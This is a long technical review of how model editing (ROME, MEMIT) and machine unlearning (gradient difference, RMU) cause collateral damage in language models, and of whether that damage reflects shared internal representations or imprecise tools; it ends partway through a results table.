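# Knowledge Entanglement: What the Side Effects of Machine Unlearning and Model Editing Reveal

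## How models store facts, and how editing and unlearning change them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text on a very large body of examples. Its abilities depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to change what a finished model knows without retraining it from scratch. A fact may be out of date, a private person may want the model to stop mentioning them, or the model may hold knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Model editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact or a small set of facts. Machine unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some body of knowledge.

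Editing and unlearning often damage more than their target. A model that has unlearned hazardous virology may also do worse on ordinary questions about infection, and a model edited to give a new answer about one physicist may give the same answer about another. Researchers call these losses collateral damage. They are a practical problem, but they may also be evidence about the model's internals. If two bodies of knowledge deteriorate together, they may share representations, processing pathways or weights. The degree of sharing is their knowledge entanglement. Alternatively, the tools may simply be crude, or they may block access to more knowledge than intended without removing it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing roughly how a model produces a fact and exactly how the tools change its weights.

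### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun before it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP (also known as the feed-forward layer), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

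h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what that layer's attention adds to the vector, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer reads the vector and adds to it rather than replacing it, so the vector acts as a channel through the whole network, usually called the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab, which studies the internals of neural networks, credit this idea to a 2021 Anthropic post. The numbers in the stream, and all others the network computes for a particular input, are called activations. They vary from text to text, while the weights stay the same. Editing or unlearning changes the weights, which then produce different activations.

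MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a store of patterns and responses. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are two weight matrices, and f is a simple function that, in the common case, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key. The layer compares x with every key, and the better the match, the larger the resulting coefficient. Each coefficient is the activation of one neuron. The layer then multiplies every row of V, the values, by the matching coefficient and adds up the results. An input that fits a key therefore brings out that key's value.

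Geva and colleagues tested whether people could recognise patterns in the text that activates each key. They sampled ten keys per layer from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who examined the fragments found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer was active on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer was active on text about television shows. Lower layers mostly had surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while upper layers had more patterns of meaning.

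A layer's output, however, combines contributions from hundreds of neurons, and each neuron contributes to many outputs. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it. The key–value description is still used with that qualification. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula.

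### ROME: rewriting one fact

The best-known editing method came out of an attempt to find where a network stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first studied which activations matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In a procedure they call causal tracing, they ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they processed the prompt normally and saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one saved activation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

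Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs' contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has memorised about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt.

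They then tested the idea by writing a false fact into one of those MLPs. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second matrix of a single MLP layer, called V above and W from here on. ROME treats W as a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns a value vector v when multiplied by a key vector k. The key is the whole pattern of neuron activations for a subject, whereas Geva and colleagues assigned a separate key to each neuron. On this view, all associations in the layer share the same matrix, and no fact has its own neuron.

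Suppose the aim is to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Once the layer has been chosen (in GPT-2 XL, edits at layer 18 carried over best to new wordings), the edit takes three steps.

1. Compute the key k∗. Meng and colleagues generate 50 short random passages, put the subject's name after each, and record the neuron activations at the last token of the name. The average is k∗. Averaging makes the key depend less on whatever text happens to come first.
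2. Compute the value v∗. A numerical search looks for the vector that, as the MLP's output at that token, makes "Paris" the likely completion. The search also has to keep the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains the same sort of thing. No weight has changed so far.
3. Change W so that the key k∗ now yields v∗:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

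The term Wk∗ is the layer's current output for the Space Needle, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the current output and the desired one. The second bracket, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, determines which inputs receive the correction. The denominator is a single number that sets the correction's size. Multiplying W′ by k∗ makes the fraction cancel, and the result is exactly v∗. The matrix added to W is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The edit can therefore change the layer's output along only one direction, whatever the input.

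The matrix C protects the other contents of the layer. It is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which directions ordinary keys use heavily. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the correction away from those directions. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and keys are twice as strong along the first axis as along the second. C holds squared strengths, so it has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Let k∗ be (1, 1). Without C, a key along either axis would receive half of the correction. With C, a key along the first axis receives a fifth and a key along the second receives four-fifths. Among all changes that satisfy W′k∗ = v∗, the change that uses C disturbs the stored associations least in total, though it still shifts the output for any key that overlaps with C⁻¹k∗.

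ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it more for studying how models store facts than for maintaining a model. The algebra is not specific to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same steps to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, because any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory.

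### Gradient difference and RMU: removing a body of knowledge

Unlearning has a less definite target than editing, because there is no new answer to write in. The usual ideal is a model that matches one that never saw the material. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) defines exact unlearning as producing a model that is indistinguishable from one retrained only on the remaining data. Retraining a large model for each request costs too much, so practical methods approximate this ideal. They need two collections of text, a forget set containing what the model should lose and a retain set containing material on which its behavior should stay the same.

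Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. In ordinary training the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text: it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token, averaged over the tokens. An algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. To unlearn, one moves them so as to raise the loss on the forget set S_F while keeping it low on the retain set S_R. With w for the weights and L(S, w) for the average loss on a set S, the quantity to minimise is

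L_diff = −L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested gradient difference as one of four baseline methods. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned two models on all of them, which means training the models further on a smaller set of texts, and tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Gradient difference draws one random retain example for every forget example, so the two terms count equally.

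Because the first term of L_diff has a minus sign, minimizing it can raise the forget loss without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. A model trained without any data about an author would still give the right answer some small probability, so its loss would be moderate. Maini and colleagues found models producing gibberish after only two passes through the forget set, even with methods that also used retain data to steady the model. Later variants limit this increase. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used a version that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts poorly. They also stopped each run once the forget loss had risen slightly above that of a model trained without the forget data, because any further increase would reflect general breakdown.

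Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, leaves the model's answers out of the calculation and works on its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Before training starts, they draw a random direction u, a vector of length one, and keep it fixed throughout. They pick a layer and compare its activations in the model under change, h_new, with those in an untouched copy, h_old. The two losses are

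L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σ ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σ ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

where the sum runs over the n tokens t of a text and ‖·‖² is squared distance. Training minimises L_forget + α·L_retain. The first loss pulls the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second holds activations on harmless text where they were. The number α sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues compute both losses at the chosen layer and update weights only there and in the two layers before it.

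The scale c should be large enough to put the point c·u further from the origin than activations normally lie. Li and colleagues observed that very large activations in an early layer leave the later layers unable to process the text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) likewise concluded that unlearning can work when c exceeds the usual length of the activation vectors on forget text, and proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets c in proportion to that length. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines.

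RMU's results depend heavily on the choice of texts. The forget set for biology was a collection of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and the one for computer security was material from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues had also assembled retain sets of harmless text in the same subjects, but they used general Wikipedia articles instead because RMU did better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. Similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. As a result, nothing in the procedure specifically protects adjacent knowledge, the harmless material closest in subject to the target.

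### Measuring the damage

For edits, the standard measure of damage is specificity, the share of unrelated facts that stay unchanged. The result depends heavily on which unrelated facts the test uses. On one benchmark, Meng and colleagues checked each edit against a fact drawn from a wide range of topics. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods, so this test showed little or no damage from any of them.

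The results were different on CounterFact, a harder test with 21,919 records. It checks whether an edit also affects neighbours, which are subjects for which the old answer is still right. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the test would cover other places in Seattle and count how often the model still rates "Seattle" as more likely than "Paris". The unedited model passed 78.1% of these checks, compared with 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after plain fine-tuning of one layer. When the edit was that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two rival editing methods also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine, while ROME left Millikan's field unchanged. The model and the edits were the same, so at least this part of the damage came from the editing method.

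The common test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so the specialists who wrote it asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Unlearning aims to bring the score down to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model that scores 25% picks the right letter no more often than chance, but its weights may still contain the knowledge.

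Unlearning researchers usually check for damage to a model's other knowledge by comparing its MMLU scores before and after a run. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced this test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. People without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. The average over all 57 subjects can hide large drops in a few of them. When RMU brought the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr close to guessing on WMDP, its overall MMLU score fell by only one point, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply.

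Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, object to dividing knowledge into a forget set and everything else. The two sets usually come from different sources, and researchers rarely report how much they overlap. A topic such as bird flu lies between weapons of mass destruction and general knowledge, so it fits neither set. They instead generate questions at increasing distance from the target and plot the loss of accuracy against distance.

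Multiple-choice scores are also coarse, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose the right letter. Change in loss captures such shifts. Wybitul and colleagues measure how much unlearning changes the loss on forget, adjacent and retain texts. They use the change because the models they compared started from different losses. With loss measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.4 means that the model now gives the correct next token about two-thirds of its former probability, on a geometric average. The researchers then compare how much each model's retain loss rises for the same rise in forget loss, which is called the retain–forget trade-off. The amount of forgetting has to be the same because a run that barely forgets anything will also do little damage.

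### The same mechanism, or the same texts?

If a model that has unlearned how to engineer viruses also becomes worse at questions about storing vaccines, it may have used some of the same machinery for both. Rinberg and colleagues describe how this could happen. Complex concepts rest on simpler ones, so removing concept A may mean removing its building blocks B and C, which would also damage a harmless concept D that depends on B. For example, if the model uses the same representation of how proteins break down for virus engineering and vaccine storage, no method could delete that representation and leave vaccine storage intact.

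The other possibility is that the two subjects appear in the same documents. Papers on viruses also mention vaccines, refrigeration, lab routine and statistics. RMU applies its forget loss to every token of a forget text, and gradient difference also raises the loss on harmless sentences when the forget set consists of whole documents. The model could then lose its knowledge of vaccine storage because the procedure trained it to, even if it stored the two kinds of knowledge completely separately. Rinberg and colleagues list this as a separate risk, that a method will link concepts that "merely co-occur in the data".

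The accounts predict different results if the forget set is rewritten to cover virus engineering without mentioning vaccines. The damage should largely disappear if it came from co-occurrence, but remain if it came from a shared mechanism. In practice the causes may be hard to separate, because texts that appeared together throughout the original training may have led the model to build a shared mechanism for them.

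Measuring damage alone cannot show which account is right. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget some of their invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated quickly, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. They took this ordering as a sign of knowledge entanglement, and it may be one. But GPT-4 had written both groups of invented authors from the same template, and the model had learned both in the same round of fine-tuning, so the damage may have followed similarity of text rather than similarity of subject.

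Wybitul and colleagues make a related criticism of the research that followed. An unlearning result depends on the model, the texts and the algorithm, but earlier studies of entanglement varied only the texts or the algorithm. A direct test has to apply the same algorithm and texts to models that differ in how much they separate the two kinds of knowledge.

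## The case that damage reveals shared machinery

An edit may harm other facts because the model stores them in the same weights as the edited fact. If so, collateral damage measures that sharing, and better tools could reduce the damage but never remove it. ROME allows an exact version of this argument, because its formula determines how far an edit moves the layer's output for the target and for every other fact.

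### How an edit reaches other facts

Take any other key k, such as the pattern of neuron activations for the Eiffel Tower when the edit concerns the Space Needle. The layer returns Wk before the edit and W′k afterwards. Substituting the ROME formula for W′ and subtracting gives

W′k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first factor is the correction the edit makes for its target. The fraction is a single number that measures the overlap between the two keys. It equals 1 when k is the same as k∗, and 0 when the keys are at right angles after C⁻¹ discounts the directions that ordinary keys use most. The edit therefore applies the target's correction to every other fact, scaled by that fact's overlap with the target.

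If C is the identity matrix, which discounts nothing, and all keys have length one, the overlap is the dot product of the two keys. When k∗ is (1, 0) and k is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so k receives 60% of the edit. A key with an overlap of 0.05 receives 5%. These figures describe the output of one layer, which later layers still process, so a 5% shift will seldom change the model's answer, though a 60% shift easily could.

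Small overlaps add up over many edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the ROME formula to a series of edits and found that the total disturbance to a fact is the sum of all the corrections, each multiplied by its own overlap. Suppose someone makes 1,000 edits with corrections of equal length, and each overlaps with an untouched fact by 0.05, with a random sign. Many of the contributions cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of edits:

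0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.6

The untouched fact has now moved about 1.6 times as far as a single edit moves its own target. Later edits do the same kind of damage to facts that were edited early.

Hu and colleagues write that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits. That would require all the contributions to point the same way, in which case 1,000 overlaps of 0.05 would total 50 instead of 1.6. But their measured overlaps were centered on zero, which favors growth with the square root of the number of edits. They also note that ROME and MEMIT, a successor that edits many facts at once, ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Small random overlaps cannot explain the faster failures, since 50 edits at 0.05 give a disturbance of only 0.35. Either some overlaps are much larger or something else goes wrong.

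The argument applies to any edit that adds a matrix D to W, not only to ROME's. Such an edit leaves the fact with key k unchanged only if Dk = 0. In a layer with n neurons, each key is a list of n numbers. If n of the stored keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then only D = 0 leaves all of their facts unchanged. A more careful method can choose which of these facts to disturb and keep each disturbance small, but any nonzero D must disturb at least one. Unlearning methods face the same limit because they also change matrices used for many texts.

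### Why superposition would make overlap unavoidable

There would be no interference if every key were at right angles to every other, but a layer with n neurons can have at most n such keys. Chen, Cao and colleagues argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) that facts usually outnumber neurons. One of the models they studied, Gemma-2 2B, has about 240,000 neurons (26 layers of 9,216 each), and Google trained it on about two trillion tokens.

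Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "is a city" or "is in French". Three neurons can hold three features at right angles to one another. With six features, some overlap is inevitable. For N directions of length one in n dimensions, where N is larger than n, a classical result known as the Welch bound says that the typical overlap (the root mean square over all pairs) cannot be smaller than

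√((N − n) / (n(N − 1)))

For six features in three dimensions, this is √(3/15), or about 0.45, so editing any one of them would pass nearly half the correction on to the others.

The unavoidable overlap shrinks quickly as networks grow. When N is much larger than n, the bound is close to 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a layer of 10,000 neurons. The number of directions that fit also grows exponentially with n if a small overlap is acceptable, so a network can store many more features with only a little noise. The noise matters even less if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs, because two overlapping features will then rarely be active together. Sparsity does not protect against interference from edits in the same way, because an edit stays in the weights and adds part of its correction every time an overlapping key appears.

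The usual evidence for superposition in trained networks comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Chen and colleagues looked for them among the neurons that help Gemma-2 models recall facts. They picked five relations, found the neurons associated with them, and then fed the models batches of 2,591 facts in which the share from those relations ranged from 0% to 100%. The neurons were active even when the batch contained no facts from those relations.

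They compared the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary. These features were mostly inactive on irrelevant facts. Erasing private information by feature instead of by neuron also did less damage to the model's general abilities. On this evidence, facts that look inseparable at the level of neurons can be told apart using these features.

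Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In one, the features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with single neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, even though the features do not interfere with one another.

### Overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues measured overlap directly, using the fraction from the ROME formula. They took 128 subjects from CounterFact, the editing benchmark, and computed the overlap between every pair in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped heavily. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models of the same family, which suggests that larger models should be easier to edit without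 side effects.

Hu and colleagues took the clustering as a sign that training pushes models to store facts at right angles, but that models lack the capacity to do so fully. That is hard to infer from this measure, because the factor C⁻¹ in effect stretches the space until keys are equally strong in all directions. In thousands of dimensions, most pairs in an evenly spread set are nearly at right angles, whether or not training arranged them that way. In the raw activations, Hu and colleagues saw no tendency toward right angles. The small overlaps are therefore roughly what the geometry alone would produce, and the rare large ones are more informative. The large ones also do far more harm, since one edit at an overlap of 0.95 disturbs a fact as much as about 360 random edits at 0.05.

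One such pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap in the first layer was above 0.95 in four models, and it was 1.00 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's mother tongue to French would also change Bukovsky's. They suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer, although different companies make them.

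Spelling may explain both cases better than meaning does. ROME takes a subject's key at the last token of its name, and in the first layer that key can include little information from earlier tokens. Both surnames end in "kovsky", and both product names end in ".1". GPT-J runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the token itself, and two names with the same last token would produce identical keys. If this is right, the sharing is real and an edit at that layer would spread, but the overlap would reveal little about how the model organises its knowledge of poets or operating systems. Editing methods usually change later layers, where Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs and, by their measure, more superposition.

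### Damage to a shared structure

Besides overlapping in pairs, facts can belong to a larger structure, such as the order of the months, and an edit to one of them might distort the whole. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested this with an artificial world of 2,048 entities, which they shuffled into three separate circular orders. Each order had eight relations, for the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on random walks through these orders, so that it learned, for example, which entity comes two steps clockwise from entity 7 in the second order.

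The trained model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the order. It did nearly as well on relations it had never seen stated directly and had to infer from their opposites. The researchers plotted its internal representations of the entities, which formed a ring that matched the circular order. The model had apparently learned the structure as well as the individual facts.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. When they corrected facts the model had got wrong, its recall fell by an average of about 22 percentage points, and it fell as much in the two other orders as in the edited one. They also replaced correct facts with false ones and varied how far the new answer lay from the old one. The table shows the results for an order that the edit was not meant to change.

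| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | −75.4 | 27.3 |

The distortion score measures how much an edit changes the distances between entities in the model's representations. It is ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖, where D₀ and D₁ are the tables of all pairwise distances before and after the edit. For the corrective edits, the score accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Plots of the damaged models showed that the ring had broken up, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering.

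They regard the effect of distance as strong evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the loss. But a more distant answer may also need a longer correction, v∗ − Wk∗. Every side effect in the ROME formula is proportional to that correction, so a longer one would increase the damage to all other facts even if there were no ring to break.

The equal damage to all three orders also has more than one possible explanation. The orders were independent random shuffles, so an edit to one has no logical consequences for the others. Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to facts being stored in overlapping directions, so that editing one would affect unrelated facts too. But a two-layer model has few places to put an edit, and the edit may have been large enough to break most of what the layer did. On CounterFact, a ROME edit to the much larger GPT-2 XL lowered the score by less than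 three points even on neighbouring facts.

Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was not trained on an artificial world. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the months, four at a time. For example, the correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September, and the edits replaced such answers with a month one, two or three months earlier. The further the edits moved the answers, the more they distorted the ring that the months form in the model's internal representations, and the more the model's accuracy fell on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU test. Accuracy fell gradually, unlike the sudden drop in the small model. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with the calendar, so the damage reached well beyond the months, but the experiment does not show how.

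### Neurons that serve a whole relation

Single neurons show a different kind of sharing. In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted causal tracing to single neurons by adding noise to the entire prompt and restoring one neuron at a time. They tested 1,000 facts that the smaller GPT-2 models had learned and found that about 1% of the neurons contributed strongly to any given fact.

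Facts with the same relation largely used the same neurons. For each relation, Zhou and colleagues found the neuron that most often appeared among the strong contributors. On average, it appeared for 99% of the relation's facts in GPT-2 small and 95% in GPT-2 medium. Relations with similar meanings also shared neurons, such as "created by" and "developed by", or "the mother tongue of" and "is a native speaker of".

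This is some of the clearest evidence for shared machinery, though that machinery may not store the facts themselves. In their causal tracing, Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject, while Zhou and colleagues also added it to the relation's words. With noise on those words, restoring a neuron that recognises "mother tongue" and makes all languages more likely would help with every fact of that kind, even if the neuron held no information about any particular person. Damaging the neuron would still affect all those facts.

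Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the sharing matters for editing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 2,000 false facts, one at a time, changing only the neurons that contributed most to each fact. To limit the damage, they simultaneously trained the model to keep its answers for other subjects with the same relation. Specificity was 79.4% with these protective examples and 56.9% when randomly chosen text replaced them, so the facts that most needed protection were those that shared the relation.

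With the protective examples still in place, changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead reduced specificity to 32.1%. Avoiding the shared neurons should have raised specificity if damage depended only on which neurons an edit changed. Random neurons are probably poorly suited to storing the new fact, so training has to change them more. Damage depends on the size of an edit as well as its location, as in the ROME formula.

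### Was superposition a misreading?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this line of reasoning by disputing superposition itself. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image model, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hardly any neuron in that model's last layer had a clear meaning. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and data but a more modern architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

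Cammarata also trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack unrelated things together. In language models, apparently unrelated meanings had often grown out of one another. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood.

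Other studies from 2026 also found neurons to be more orderly than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

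That result came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In each of four families, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These counts do not show whether a neuron's uses are related, so they leave Cammarata's main claim untested. They do suggest that different texts will have many neurons in common. If two tokens each used a random 21.5% of the neurons, each would share about a fifth of its neurons with the other.

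*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to addressing how facts share neurons. Earlier studies mostly described neurons by the inputs that activate them, but this one examined the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal state into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt the lens's averages, and they propose an improved version. The exact percentage may therefore change.

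One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the older method could mislead. It is active on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", so it has one function that is useful for two unrelated facts, although its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

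### What remains of the argument

Edits could still interfere with unrelated facts if every neuron were this specific. The "John" neuron has only one meaning, but two unrelated facts depend on it. If an edit renamed the password cracker by making this neuron add "Peter", it would also push the model towards "Peter" as the author of the Gospel. The effect would probably be small, because other neurons also contribute to each fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

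The overlap in the ROME formula depends on which neurons two facts both activate and how strongly, regardless of what each neuron represents. Suppose C is the identity and two facts each activate 100 neurons, all equally and with the same sign. Even if every neuron has one clear meaning, the overlap is 0.05 when the facts share five neurons and 0.6 when they share 60.

The dispute does affect which facts we should expect an edit to damage. If networks pack unrelated features together wherever there is room, an edit should cause slight damage in unpredictable places. Shone and Dunlap found, however, that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. An edit should then mainly damage facts that use the same concepts, including those that share only a name with the target, such as who wrote the Gospel. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that similar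 relations share neurons, and with the results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, which harmed neighbouring facts more than randomly chosen ones. It fits less well with the results from Nishi and colleagues' artificial world, where an edit damaged unrelated orders just as badly.

Shared concepts are thus a better-supported source of interference than arbitrary packing, at least in large language models. The evidence so far is mostly indirect, because researchers have identified neurons and directions that facts share but have seldom compared that sharing with the damage to each fact. They have since tested whether the similarity of two facts' gradients predicts how much an edit to one affects the other, and whether reducing only the entanglement reduces the damage. All of this work also concerns editing more than unlearning. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,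 Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. The side effects of such methods may reflect how they block access more than how the model stores knowledge.

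## The case that damage comes from imprecise tools

ROME and plain fine-tuning can make the same edits to the same model and do very different amounts of harm to neighbouring facts, so at least some collateral damage depends on the tool. A stronger claim is that nearly all of it does. On this view, a model's facts are separate enough to change one at a time, but the available methods change too much or change the wrong thing. A better method should then reduce the damage without retraining or redesigning the model. Researchers have repeatedly tried to develop such methods for both editing and unlearning.

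### The losses to explain

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on tasks unrelated to the edits. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND (in which a second network turns fine-tuning gradients into edits) and KN (which changes the few neurons most closely linked to a fact). The eight tasks included arithmetic word problems, summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. Scores fluctuated but generally fell as ROME edits accumulated. A single KN edit brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on all eight tasks.

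Gu and colleagues blame the size of the edits. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, about 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of changes in each edit that are largest relative to the original values and discards the rest. The edits kept more than 94% of their effectiveness, and the models did better on most general tasks than after unrestricted edits, although sentiment analysis remained a problem. Apparently, more than half of the changes in each edit had contributed little to the new fact.

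Some edits cause sudden failure. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of a model and measured the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss. A perplexity of 50 is roughly equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. Of the 21,919 edits, each made with ROME, 77 pushed perplexity above 1,000 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the worst case for each model. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, with guessing scoring 50%, and LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage.

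| Model | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
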